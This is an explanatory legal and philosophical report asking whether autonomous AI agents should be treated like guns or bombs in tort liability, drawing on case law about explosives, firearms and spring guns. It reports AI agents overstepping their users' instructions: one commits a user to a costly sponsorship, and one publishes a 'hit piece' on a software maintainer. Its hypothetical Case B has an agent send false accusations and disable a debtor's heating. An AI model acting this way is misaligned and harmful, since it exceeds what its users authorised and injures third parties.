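# Is an AI agent a weapon? Autonomy and the analogy with guns and bombs

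## What a weapon is in moral and legal reasoning, and what autonomy changes

When one person shoots another, courts and most people hold the shooter responsible and treat the gun as an instrument. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI agent, which is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. People already use agents to write code, send messages, negotiate and spend money. If an agent injures someone, it may be that no person chose the injury or the victim. Lawyers and philosophers therefore disagree about whether to treat the agent like the gun, its user like the shooter and its developer like the gun maker, and about who is responsible for the harm if the analogy fails.

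In this report, the developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One company or person can have more than one of these roles.

### The gun and the bomb

A gun is close to a pure instrument. The shooter chooses whom to shoot, when to fire and where to aim, and the gun supplies the force and range. A competent shooter also knows roughly what pulling the trigger will do. Guns misfire and bullets ricochet, but the things that can go wrong are few and familiar, and each usually involves a human decision that can be examined, such as firing in a crowded place or selling a gun with a faulty safety catch.

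A bomb hurts whoever is in range, and the person who planted it may be miles away and unable to name a single victim. Nobody thinks this makes the bomber less responsible. The bomber chose the place and time and knows how explosives behave, and this knowledge of the danger makes up for not aiming at anyone in particular.

Guns and bombs share the role of a weapon. They make an event more dangerous but make none of the choices for which people hold someone responsible. A thing can have this role even when its user has little control over exactly whom it hurts, as with a bomb.

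### Running unattended, choosing means, choosing targets

Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition of an AI agent. They quote OpenAI, which describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, which describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's wording is mostly about the user's absence, while Anthropic's is mostly about who chooses the steps. People call both of these autonomy, and also use the word for a system that chooses whom to act upon.

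*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's role, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it works all day in the background without supervision. A time bomb also runs unattended, so autonomy in this sense does not by itself stop something from serving as a weapon.

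An AI agent can choose the means to a goal that a person has set. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by who controls what gets done, when and how. In a simple tool-calling system, people choose which functions run and the model controls how. In a multi-step agent, people choose only which functions are available, and the system controls which of them run, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how", and illustrates it with a *New York Times* report from March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to sleep. By morning the agent had agreed on his behalf to a corporate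 sponsorship that he had never seen, at a cost of 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

An agent may also choose a target. Yao recounts a February 2026 report by a software maintainer whose project had turned down a coding agent's contribution. The agent then wrote and published a personal "hit piece" about the maintainer. Its operator had given it wide freedom to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, and reportedly did not review the post before it went out. By this account, nobody had directed the agent to target the maintainer.

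An agent "chooses" here only in the sense that the selection took place as the software ran and no person made it. None of these capacities amounts to moral autonomy, the self-government that philosophers treat as a basis for responsibility and personhood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, responsibility requires autonomy in that strong sense, but technical autonomy, which is a matter of degree and relative to human control, can exist without raising any question of responsibility. Being a moral agent traditionally requires knowledge of the world, the ability to act in it, the ability to act on reasons, and the capacity to suffer or enjoy. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) likewise regard robots as tools within human practices, and deny that calling a robot autonomous makes it free in Kant's sense. An agent can therefore select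 a victim without being the sort of thing that deserves blame. This distinguishes it from guns and ordinary bombs, which don't select victims, and from normal adults, who can deserve blame.

### The legal terms

Most of the dispute takes place in tort law, the branch of private law under which an injured person sues whoever wronged them. The most frequent tort claim is *negligence*, liability for harm one does by failing to take reasonable care. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the defendant's good intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes the leading case, in which a farmer learned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. His efforts to reduce the risk increased it, and the hayrick caught fire and burned a neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable even though it accepted that he had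 done his best.

Negligence depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on AI agents, gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open while restocking. A customer falling in is the kind of harm one would expect. Foreseeability depends heavily on how broadly one describes the kind of harm, since it is easier to foresee that an agent might defame somebody than that it will write to a particular employer on a particular night.

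Under *strict liability*, care is no defence, so a dog owner who took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay when the dog bites. Courts apply the same rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when done with care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of storing explosives in a populated area. It also notes that courts hesitate to add to the list and typically do not impose this liability on the manufacturer of a dangerous object after its sale.

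Manufacturers instead face *products liability*, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from a defective product. If a portable charger bursts into flames in normal use, its owner can recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the owner does have to show that a commercial seller sold the charger in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. In practice, van der Merwe and colleagues note, the doctrine is strict in some respects and close to negligence in others, and the mix differs between American states.

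*Vicarious liability* is liability for a wrong that someone else commits. In the Congressional Research Service's example, an employer is liable when an employee carelessly crashes the company car on company business. The employer is ordinarily not liable for what employees do outside the scope of their work. The doctrine applies only when a person has committed a wrong, which is one reason it fits software awkwardly.

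A *superseding cause* is a later act or event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Suppose a driver carelessly knocks down a garden wall, and the next day a passer-by with a grudge throws one of the loose bricks through the owner's window. The driver pays for the wall but not the window. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a later human act has this effect only if the person acts voluntarily, independently of any motive the first wrongdoer supplied, and with great culpability, usually intent. The person must also be a responsible agent, which rules out the very young and the insane. Abnormally large natural events and extraordinary coincidences can also be superseding causes.

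Even a deliberate crime may not break the chain of causation. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, when an independent act also contributes to physical harm, the earlier wrongdoer is liable for the harms that result from the risks that made the earlier conduct wrongful (quoted in Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009). A caretaker who forgets to lock a building may therefore remain liable when vandals wreck it, because the lock was meant to keep vandals out.

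A working gun meets none of the conditions for a superseding cause. It has no motives, culpability or will, and the result when it fires is not freakish.

### Case A and Case B

Two invented cases help to separate the issues. In both, a user with debts to collect leaves an agent running overnight. The agent, its developer and its access to email and the web are the same.

In Case A, the user orders the agent to harass a named debtor, and it sends the debtor threatening messages until morning.

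In Case B, the user orders the agent to recover the debts but does not say how. The agent decides on its own to send false accusations about one debtor to that debtor's employer.

| | Runs unattended? | Who chooses the means? | Who chooses the target? | Harm foreseeable to the user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | No | Shooter | Shooter | Yes |
| Time bomb | Yes | Bomber | Nobody, beyond the choice of place and time | Yes, in kind |
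| Case A | Yes | Agent, within an order to harass | User | Yes |
| Case B | Yes | Agent | Agent, from among the user's debtors | Disputed |

Van der Merwe and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "intentional misuse" of a model and "autonomous misbehavior". Their example of the latter is a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They think a developer who took too little care could plausibly be liable in either situation. They also note that the duty of care is more limited for reputational and emotional injury than for damage to bodies and property. Guns and bombs cause physical damage and the agent in Case B does not, so a court might refuse to extend a rule about guns to Case B for a reason unrelated to autonomy. To see what autonomy changes, one has to compare cases with the same type of injury.

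### The disanalogy argument

The argument that AI agents are not like weapons relies on a disanalogy, a difference between the two that stops a conclusion about weapons from applying to AI agents.

1. A weapon makes no choices.
2. A weapon's effects are foreseeable to its user.
3. A weapon's user controls when and at whom it acts.
4. An AI agent may lack all of these features: it makes choices, its user may be unable to foresee the effects, and its user may control neither the timing nor the target.
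5. Therefore, conclusions about responsibility for harm with weapons do not automatically carry over to harm by AI agents.

The premise that weapons make no choices is true of guns and ordinary bombs but not of autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The premise about control is doubtful even for bombs, as the absent bomber shows. The argument therefore depends mostly on foreseeability. Herbosch (2025) writes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI produces outcomes its developers or deployers "cannot fully anticipate", which leaves open whether they can anticipate the kind of harm.

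The word "may" in the fourth premise also matters, because the argument applies only in Case B. In Case A the user named the victim and wanted the harm, and the agent chose little more than the wording and the timing. The common law maxim for such a user is that "no harm is too remote if intended".

Even there, the conclusion only removes the rule for weapons without replacing it, which is why people can base three incompatible positions on it.

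One view is that no one is responsible. The user did not choose the false accusations, the developer did not foresee them, and the agent cannot deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. A legal version of this view relies on the doctrine of superseding cause. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, reports a suggestion that learning systems may behave so unpredictably that courts could view their behaviour as a superseding cause of any harm they do. This does not fit the doctrine well. A later human actor breaks the chain of causation by being culpable and responsible, and the victim can then sue that actor. An AI agent's later acts also make a difference, but the agent is neither culpable nor responsible. Its behaviour would have to count as something like a freak storm, which is hard to argue when a user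 starts the agent on purpose, with software that a company supplies for such tasks.

A defender of AI companies can argue instead that the developer is less responsible than a gun maker. A gun maker knows exactly how its product wounds, while the developer in Case B built a general-purpose system, and the accusations came from a choice that nobody designed. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers even from liability for enabling foreseeable misuse, so it would seem odd to treat the developer more harshly for something harder to foresee. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, also warns that imposing liability too readily can discourage useful innovation, and wants users who understand a tool's risks to stay accountable for using it. But gun makers' protection is easier to accept when the victim can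 at least sue the shooter, and Case B has nobody in the shooter's position.

That gap also leads to the opposite position, that the developer is more responsible than a gun maker because no human wrongdoer stands in between. Interface argues that liability should move towards developers as users lose control. Its model is the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which the person in charge of a self-driving car is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Yao goes further and would place strict product liability on the developer when an agent drifts away from anything its users asked for. Yao is more guarded about the "hit piece", and makes the operator's share of responsibility depend on how much autonomy the operator knowingly granted and on any warning signs the operator ignored.

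Interface also warns that its own principle could lead users who expect to escape liability to launch the most autonomous agents carelessly. Nor does the control a user gives up automatically pass to the developer, who may have been no better able to predict the letter to the employer. The case for holding the developer more liable is much stronger if the developer could foresee this kind of harm and the user could not. That would be true in Case B if the developer had watched the agent lie in testing to reach a goal, since the user has seen only the product page.

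## Court decisions on guns and explosives

American courts hold blasters liable for the damage they do even if they took every precaution, but almost never hold gun makers liable when somebody commits a crime with a gun. Anyone who wants courts to treat an AI developer like one of these businesses therefore has to choose which one. The difference between explosives and guns explains only part of the difference in results. Blasters use their explosives themselves, while gun makers sell guns to other people, and in the gun cases it was a criminal who harmed the victim.

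### Why blasters pay without fault

In February 1928 a hut full of dynamite exploded at Bellows Falls, Vermont, where a construction company was working on a hydroelectric project. The company used the hut to warm dynamite before blasting. The explosion killed three workers. It also shattered a house 935 feet away, where Delia Exner and her husband ran a restaurant and let rooms, and threw her out of bed.

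In *Exner v. Sherman Power Const. Co.* (1931), the Second Circuit upheld a judgment against a company that had stored dynamite in a hut near Exner's house, although the court accepted that nobody had proved negligence. A Vermont statute limited the storage of dynamite within fifty rods (825 feet) of an inhabited building, but her house was outside that distance. A deputy fire marshal had approved the site. The company's president testified that a hut farther away would have meant carrying dynamite through the streets more often, at greater risk to residents.

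Judge Augustus Hand wrote that dynamite is so dangerous that its owners ought to use it at their own risk. He reasoned that when neither the company nor the neighbour is at fault, the company should bear the loss because it brought in the danger for profit. He cited Oliver Wendell Holmes for the same idea, that whoever brings a peril into a community should carry "the risk of the venture". Other courts had made blasters pay without fault for damage from flying rocks but not from shock waves. Hand saw no practical difference between the two, or between dynamite that explodes during blasting and dynamite that explodes in storage.

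The construction company relied on an earlier case in which a railway had escaped liability after a car of dynamite blew up in its freight yard. The Second Circuit explained that the railway, as a common carrier, had to accept such cargo and so was liable only for negligence. The construction company, however, had chosen to bring the dynamite to Bellows Falls.

New York was slower to hold blasters liable without proof of negligence. Under *Booth*, an 1893 decision, a neighbour had to prove negligence unless the blast threw rocks or other material onto the property. The *Booth* judges feared that a stricter rule would keep owners from improving their land. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. Spano sued for the damage without trying to prove negligence.

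In *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969), the New York Court of Appeals overruled *Booth*. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the issue was who should pay for the damage, "the person who engaged in the dangerous activity or the innocent neighbor", since Spano was not asking anyone to stop blasting. Blasting carries a substantial risk however careful the blaster is, so Fuld saw no reason to make the neighbour pay just because the blaster had been careful.

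Under strict liability, Spano did not have to show that the contractors were careless but still had to show that the blast caused the damage. The contractors' expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance, and the New York Court of Appeals sent the case back so that a lower court could weigh the evidence.

### The Restatement tests

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has tried three times in its Restatements of Torts to state the general rule behind the dynamite cases. The 1938 version called an activity "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage.

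The 1977 version, the Second Restatement, changed the label to "abnormally dangerous" and asked courts to consider six factors:

- whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage;
- whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
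- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement, from 2010, returned to a two-part test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage.

Driving shows why common usage matters. Cars injure far more people than blasting does, and some danger remains however well people drive. But nearly everybody drives, so an injured pedestrian usually has to prove that the driver was careless. Under the 1938 and 2010 tests, common usage rules out strict liability. Under the 1977 test, it is one of six factors, and the others could in principle outweigh it. For AI agents, the answer may depend on whether a court looks at developing them or using them. Only a few firms develop the most capable models, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, but many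 people use them.

Foreseeability also matters under strict liability. The Second Restatement limits liability to the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, though the particular harm need not be predictable. A blasting company is liable for a broken window even if it could not predict which window would break. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to hold the blaster strictly liable, because the risk of frightening mink is not why the law treats blasting as unusually dangerous.

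### Handing a gun to the wrong person

A person who neither fires a gun nor wants anyone hurt can still be liable for a shooting. In *Dixon v. Bell*, an English case of 1816, Bell had left a loaded gun at his lodgings and sent a servant girl of thirteen or fourteen to fetch it. He asked the landlord to take out the priming, the small amount of powder that sets off the main charge. The landlord did so and gave the girl the gun. She pointed it in play at Dixon's young son and pulled the trigger. It went off, and the boy lost an eye. The court upheld an award against Bell because, having loaded the gun, he had to make sure it was harmless, and he should have had the charge removed as well as the priming.

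Lawyers now treat *Dixon* as an early case of *negligent entrustment*. *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, a guide by the litigation group Everytown Law for lawyers suing the gun industry, describes this as giving someone access to a potentially dangerous thing when the owner knows, or reasonably should know, that the recipient poses a risk. The recipient might be a child, a drunk, or a customer who has just threatened to kill his wife. If a dealer sells that customer a gun and he shoots her, he is fully responsible, but the dealer can also be liable because the dealer had reason to expect the shooting.

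Negligent entrustment therefore depends on what the supplier knew about a particular recipient. It gives victims little help against a manufacturer that ships thousands of pistols to wholesalers and never meets the people who eventually buy them. In the 1980s, several victims tried to sue manufacturers on a theory that did not require such knowledge.

### Why gun makers escape strict liability

In July 1982 an inmate breaking out of the Rocky Butte Jail in Oregon shot Irving Burkett in the head. According to Burkett's complaint, the gun was smaller than a derringer, and its makers had designed it to be worn as an ornament on a belt buckle. A federal court dismissed his claims for negligence and a defective product. He then argued that designing, making and marketing such guns was itself an abnormally dangerous activity.

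The Oregon Supreme Court rejected this claim in *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985). In *Koos v. Roth* (1982), the court had explained strict liability for dynamite by the intrinsic dangerousness of explosives. Burkett did not contend that making or marketing the gun was dangerous apart from what people later did with it. The judges left open whether *using* such a gun might count as abnormally dangerous. They also did not decide whether the inmate's crime was a superseding cause, since the claim had already failed.

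Thomas Delahanty, a police officer whom John Hinckley shot while trying to assassinate President Reagan, also lost his case against the maker of Hinckley's gun. The D.C. Circuit issued the final ruling in *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1990), but it only adopted the answer that the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the local high court, had given the year before. The reasoning is in that earlier opinion, *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989).

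Delahanty argued that the gun was a defective product, but he could point to no malfunction. He said the maker should have warned about criminal misuse, but the judges answered that everyone already knows guns are dangerous. He also argued that marketing cheap, concealable handguns was abnormally dangerous, but the court, quoting a federal judge, replied that a handgun injury is not the direct result of the sale "but rather the result of actions taken by a third party". His negligence claim failed because people are generally not liable for others' crimes without a special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils. He had also suggested no reasonable way for a manufacturer to screen buyers.

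The doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities covers people who carry on an activity, so it would not make a dynamite manufacturer strictly liable merely for selling dynamite to a careful contractor. A like-for-like comparison would match the blaster with the shooter and the dynamite maker with the gun maker. These decisions are often summarized as a rule that guns are less dangerous in law than dynamite, but the judges did not quite hold that.

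Whether selling guns counts as abnormally dangerous also depends on whose care is assumed. Manufacturers know that some buyers will not behave reasonably, and no amount of care at the factory changes that. The Third Restatement's test favours manufacturers because an activity is abnormally dangerous only if the danger remains when *everyone* involved takes care, including whoever ends up holding the gun. A robber is not taking care, so the robbery does not count towards the danger of selling guns. If a court accepts this wording, criminal misuse can almost never make an activity abnormally dangerous, however common the misuse is.

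The distinction between sale and use is harder to draw for an AI agent. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that makers usually escape strict liability once a dangerous object has left their control. A gun maker loses control of a pistol when it leaves the factory, but many agents run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can monitor, change or stop them. Such a developer is more like the company with the dynamite hut than like Freedom Arms. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is closer to the gun maker.

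### Maryland's exception

One court did briefly make gun makers strictly liable. A robber shot Olen Kelley in the chest at the grocery store where he worked, and Kelley sued the German company that had designed and marketed the revolver. In *Kelley v. R.G. Industries, Inc* (1985), the judges of the Supreme Court of Maryland first rejected strict liability for handguns in general, as other courts had. Maryland applied the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities only to owners and occupiers of land, and a working handgun was not a defective product. The judges compared it to a car, which is dangerous but works normally when a driver runs down pedestrians, and is defective if its petrol tank is placed where it could easily explode in a rear-end collision.

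The Supreme Court of Maryland then created a new rule for "Saturday Night Specials", which are cheap, short-barrelled, badly made and easily hidden handguns. Anyone in the chain from manufacturer to retailer could be liable if a criminal shot an innocent person with such a gun. The court found that these guns were nearly useless for sport, police work or self-defence, and that their makers knew or should have known that buyers would use them mainly for crime. It compared the situation to a Michigan case about a company that marketed slingshots directly to children, where the danger also came from the intended customers. The court wrote that the maker was "certainly more at fault" than the victim.

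In *Kelley*, the robber's free choice did not protect the manufacturer. The judges thought that a company could share responsibility for a crime if it sold a product with hardly any use except crime. This reasoning gives little support to suits against the developers of general-purpose agents, which have many lawful uses. It would apply more naturally to an agent sold mainly for harassment or fraud.

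Other courts refused to follow *Kelley*. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals thought the category too vague, and found it odd that people shot with cheap guns could recover damages but not those shot with expensive, more accurate ones. Powell and Potthast (1988) made similar objections in *House Bill 1131* and cited research that most guns used in crime were stolen and of good quality. Powell had represented several handgun manufacturers, but the objection about vagueness has merit because *Kelley* left juries to decide case by case which guns qualified.

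Maryland's legislature overrode the decision in 1988 with an Act that ended strict liability for a third person's criminal use of any firearm. The Act also banned the manufacture and sale of certain handguns and set up a board to list the permitted ones. Voters ratified it that November by 927,947 to 663,424, according to the certified result in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1989* (1989). The Act still addressed the judges' concern about these guns, but it had a board assess them before sale instead of leaving that to juries after a shooting.

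### The 2005 Act

Victims, cities and states continued to sue the gun industry on other grounds, and in 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. Its text, in the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), bars civil suits against manufacturers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm that results from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of them. Among its stated findings is that it would be an abuse of the legal system to hold an industry liable for harm "solely caused by others". There are six exceptions. A suit may go ahead if:

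- a court has convicted the defendant of knowingly transferring a gun for use in certain crimes, and the victim of the crime is suing;
- a seller was guilty of negligent entrustment, or of *negligence per se*, which means negligence that consists in breaking a safety law;
- a manufacturer or seller knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, and this was a proximate cause of the harm (the "predicate exception");
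- the claim is for breach of contract or warranty in connection with the purchase;
- a defect in design or manufacture directly caused death, injury or property damage when someone used the gun as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way;
- the Attorney General is enforcing federal firearms law.

The exception for defects does not apply if a "volitional act that constituted a criminal offense" caused the gun to fire. In that case, the United States Code requires courts to treat the criminal act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A robber's victim therefore cannot rely on the exception even if the pistol was defective because it lacked a safety device that would have stopped the robber from firing it. Judges might otherwise have accepted or rejected the argument that the criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation, but Congress made it a fixed rule.

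Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026) explains that courts usually ask first whether a suit falls under the general ban and then whether an exception saves it, and stresses that some suits survive. A companion chapter, Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, notes that many states have passed "industry accountability laws" and that violating one can make a suit possible. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a June discussion draft from Senator Curtis's office, would instead strengthen the immunity and require courts to dismiss pending suits that it covers.

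The U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the predicate exception in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers bought in the United States and delivered to drug cartels. To qualify for the exception, Mexico argued that the companies had themselves broken the law by aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers. An appeals court let the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

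Justice Kagan wrote that a person aids and abets a crime only by taking some active step to further it and wanting it to succeed. The Court contrasted two of its earlier cases. In one, a mail-order pharmacy had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, offered him discounts and pressed him to buy more despite warnings from the authorities. That made the pharmacy a participant in his illegal drug business. In the other, the Court found that social media companies had not participated in an ISIS attack, although they knew the terrorist group's supporters used their platforms and failed to remove enough of the material.

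Mexico's complaint looked more like the second case. Mexico said the manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers, but the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, and the complaint did not name the dealers. Mexico said the manufacturers should have policed their distribution, but failing to act is rarely aiding and abetting. Mexico also objected to designs such as a pistol called "El Jefe", and the Court answered that these might appeal to law-abiding buyers too. At most, Mexico had plausibly alleged that the companies knew of some dealers' lawbreaking and were indifferent to it.

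The decision is narrow. The U.S. Supreme Court said it did not need to decide whether gun makers proximately cause gun crime, and the Act covers only guns and ammunition. But the Court also said that ordinary merchants do not become accomplices just by knowing that some customers will misuse their goods. That reasoning could help an AI developer in Case A, where the user orders an agent to harass a debtor, because the developer would resemble such a merchant. In Case B, the agent itself decides to send false accusations to the debtor's employer. If the user committed no crime, there is nobody the developer could have aided, so the case must depend on the developer's own conduct.

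### When a criminal sets off the explosive

Human choice is not all that separates guns from dynamite, because a company can be liable even when a criminal detonates its explosives. The Alaska Supreme Court held this in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves had stolen explosives from a storage magazine near Anchorage and later blew up the magazine to hide the theft. It held about 80,000 pounds of explosives, and the blast damaged buildings up to two miles away.

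The court held the storer strictly liable and declined to apply the six factors. It then rejected the argument that the thieves' crime was a superseding cause. An explosion was the danger that made the storer strictly liable for keeping explosives in the magazine. Destroying a building to conceal a theft was not unusual enough to excuse the storer, and thieves had broken into the magazine before.

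The bombers of the World Trade Center in 1993 and Oklahoma City in 1995 used fertilizer products to make their explosives. Victims of the Oklahoma City attack sued a company, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate as ordinary fertilizer. A federal appeals court rejected the suit in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998). It held that the bombers' crime was a supervening (or superseding) cause. The company could not reasonably have foreseen the crime, the court held, because making such a bomb took other ingredients, some hard to get, and skill in mixing and detonating them.

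After the World Trade Center was bombed in 1993, its owner argued that fertilizer manufacturers should have made their products harder to detonate. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), another federal appeals court found that the companies had no duty to guard against the bombing. It reasoned that the products were not dangerous when they left the factory and that the terrorists had made them into a bomb.

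A criminal chose the harm in all three cases, so that choice alone cannot explain the different results. The Alaskan company still possessed the explosives, and they exploded where it kept them. The fertilizer companies had sold a farm product that strangers later made into bombs, and the claims against them rested on negligence and product defects rather than on storing explosives. Neither a developer citing *Gaines-Tabb* nor a victim citing *Yukon* can claim a general rule about whether a criminal's act relieves a supplier of liability.

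### Two questions

Much of the pattern in these cases depends on whether the danger remains when people take care and whether a responsible human being chose the harm. The explosives cases involve physical harm, but Case A and Case B do not. To compare them in the table, suppose the agent can also control the heating in the debtor's house and shuts it off in midwinter, so that the pipes burst. In Case A the user ordered this, and in Case B the agent chose it as a way to collect the debt.

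| Situation | Danger remains under careful use? | Responsible human chooses the harm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's blast damages a garage | Yes | No | Contractor liable without fault |
| Thieves blow up stored explosives | Yes | Yes | Storer liable without fault |
| Criminal shoots someone with a working gun | No, on the courts' view | Yes | Maker not strictly liable |
| Terrorists make a bomb from fertilizer | No | Yes | Maker not liable |
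| Servant girl fires a gun her employer left loaded | No | No | Employer liable for negligence |
| Case A | Disputed | Yes, the user | User liable; developer can argue like a gun maker |
| Case B | Disputed | No | Unsettled |

Defendants in the table were liable unless a responsible person chose the harm. The contractor was liable without proof of fault because care could not make blasting safe, and the girl's employer was liable because a little more care would have made the gun safe. Case B belongs with one of these two, depending on how dangerous agents remain when people build and use them carefully. If they remain very dangerous, the developer might still avoid strict liability by showing that agents are now in common use.

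The usual defence of gun makers relies on somebody else's wrongdoing, so it does not work well in Case B. In *Delahanty* the wrongdoer was the third party whose actions caused the injury, and under the 2005 Act it is the person whose criminal act becomes the sole proximate cause. The user in Case B gave a lawful order to collect debts. The user may have been careless in leaving the agent unsupervised, but that is much less serious than choosing to burst someone's pipes.

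Gun makers also argue that their product worked as designed. A developer can hardly say this of an agent that damages a house to collect a debt. The agent looks more like the car with the badly placed petrol tank in *Kelley* than like a working pistol. Products liability may still not cover it. Van der Merwe and colleagues reported in 2024 that courts had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical one.

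Even if the developer loses a defence, the victim still has to prove negligence or a defect, or persuade a court that running agents is abnormally dangerous. *Dixon* is the closest of the gun cases because the girl who fired was too young to bear the responsibility, but her employer, Bell, paid the damages, not the gunsmith. By analogy, the natural defendant in Case B is the user, who gave the agent control of the heating. The analogy extends to the developer only if the developer also knew, or should have known, that the agent could not be trusted with that control. But Bell knew that his gun was loaded, and the user may have no comparable knowledge of the agent.

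## Court decisions on traps, animals and self-spreading programs

Courts ruled on dangerous things that act without a person controlling them long before software existed. Early cases involved guns that landowners rigged to fire at intruders and animals that hurt people while their keepers were elsewhere. A later case involved a student's program that spread across the internet in 1988 faster than he could stop it. These cases may supply a rule for AI agents even if autonomy takes the agents outside the rules for ordinary weapons.

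### The squib that changed hands

Shepherd threw a lit squib, a small firework, into a crowded covered market in Milborne Port, Somerset. It landed on the table of Yates, who sold gingerbread. A bystander named Willis grabbed it and threw it across the market to protect himself. It fell among the goods of another trader, Ryal, who also threw it away. It hit Scott in the face as it exploded, and he lost an eye.

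In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), a majority of the judges held Shepherd liable. Scott had sued for trespass, which then required a direct injury, so the judges had to decide whether the later throws were new acts or a continuation of Shepherd's. Chief Justice De Grey thought they were a continuation, because Shepherd had intended "not any particular mischief, but mischief indiscriminate and wanton", and because Willis and Ryal were protecting themselves and so were not free agents. Justice Nares compared Shepherd to someone who turns a mad ox loose in a crowd.

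Justice Blackstone dissented. He thought that Willis and Ryal had each acted on his own judgment and given the squib a new direction. But he accepted that the case would be different if someone turned loose a wild beast or a madman, because these "are only instruments in the hand of the first agent". He also thought that Scott could probably have recovered from Shepherd with another kind of suit.

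The judges therefore disagreed about when a human go-between counts as free, and none of them suggested that an ox could relieve its owner of liability. An AI agent is harder to classify because it responds to circumstances, as Willis and Ryal did, but can't be sued, whereas Blackstone would have let Scott sue Ryal. The majority also relied on the fact that Shepherd's first act was unlawful and likely to hurt somebody. The user in Case A, who orders the agent to harass a debtor, is in a similar position, but the user in Case B only asks the agent to recover money owed.

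### Spring guns

A spring gun fires when someone touches a wire or opens a door. Landowners in England used them against thieves and poachers until Parliament banned most uses in 1827.

Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a walled garden nearly a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth £20, he set a spring gun there, with wires strung across several paths about fifteen inches above the ground, and put up no notice. According to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a summary for law students, Bird was nineteen and had entered the garden to catch an escaped peafowl when the gun wounded him above the knee.

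Bird won *Bird v Holbrook* in 1828. Justice Burrough pointed out that Holbrook could not even have taken Bird into custody had he been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". The lack of a notice also mattered. In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), which an American court described in *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a man gathering nuts stepped on a wire in a wood where the owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns. He lost because he knew the guns were there. This defence would be hard to extend to the user of an AI agent, since the agent in Case A or Case B seeks out a debtor who has stayed at home.

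The best-known American case concerns Edward and Bertha Briney, who owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had been breaking into for ten years. In June 1967 they fastened a shotgun to a bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, but lowered it to hit the legs at his wife's suggestion. Five weeks later Marvin Katko broke in to steal old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and blew away part of his right leg.

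In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld a jury's award of $30,000 to Katko, including $10,000 in punitive damages. Owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property, and using a machine gives them no greater right than they would have in person. The court quoted a U.S. Supreme Court opinion that an injury caused by such a machine is "no more justified than if he had held the gun and fired it".

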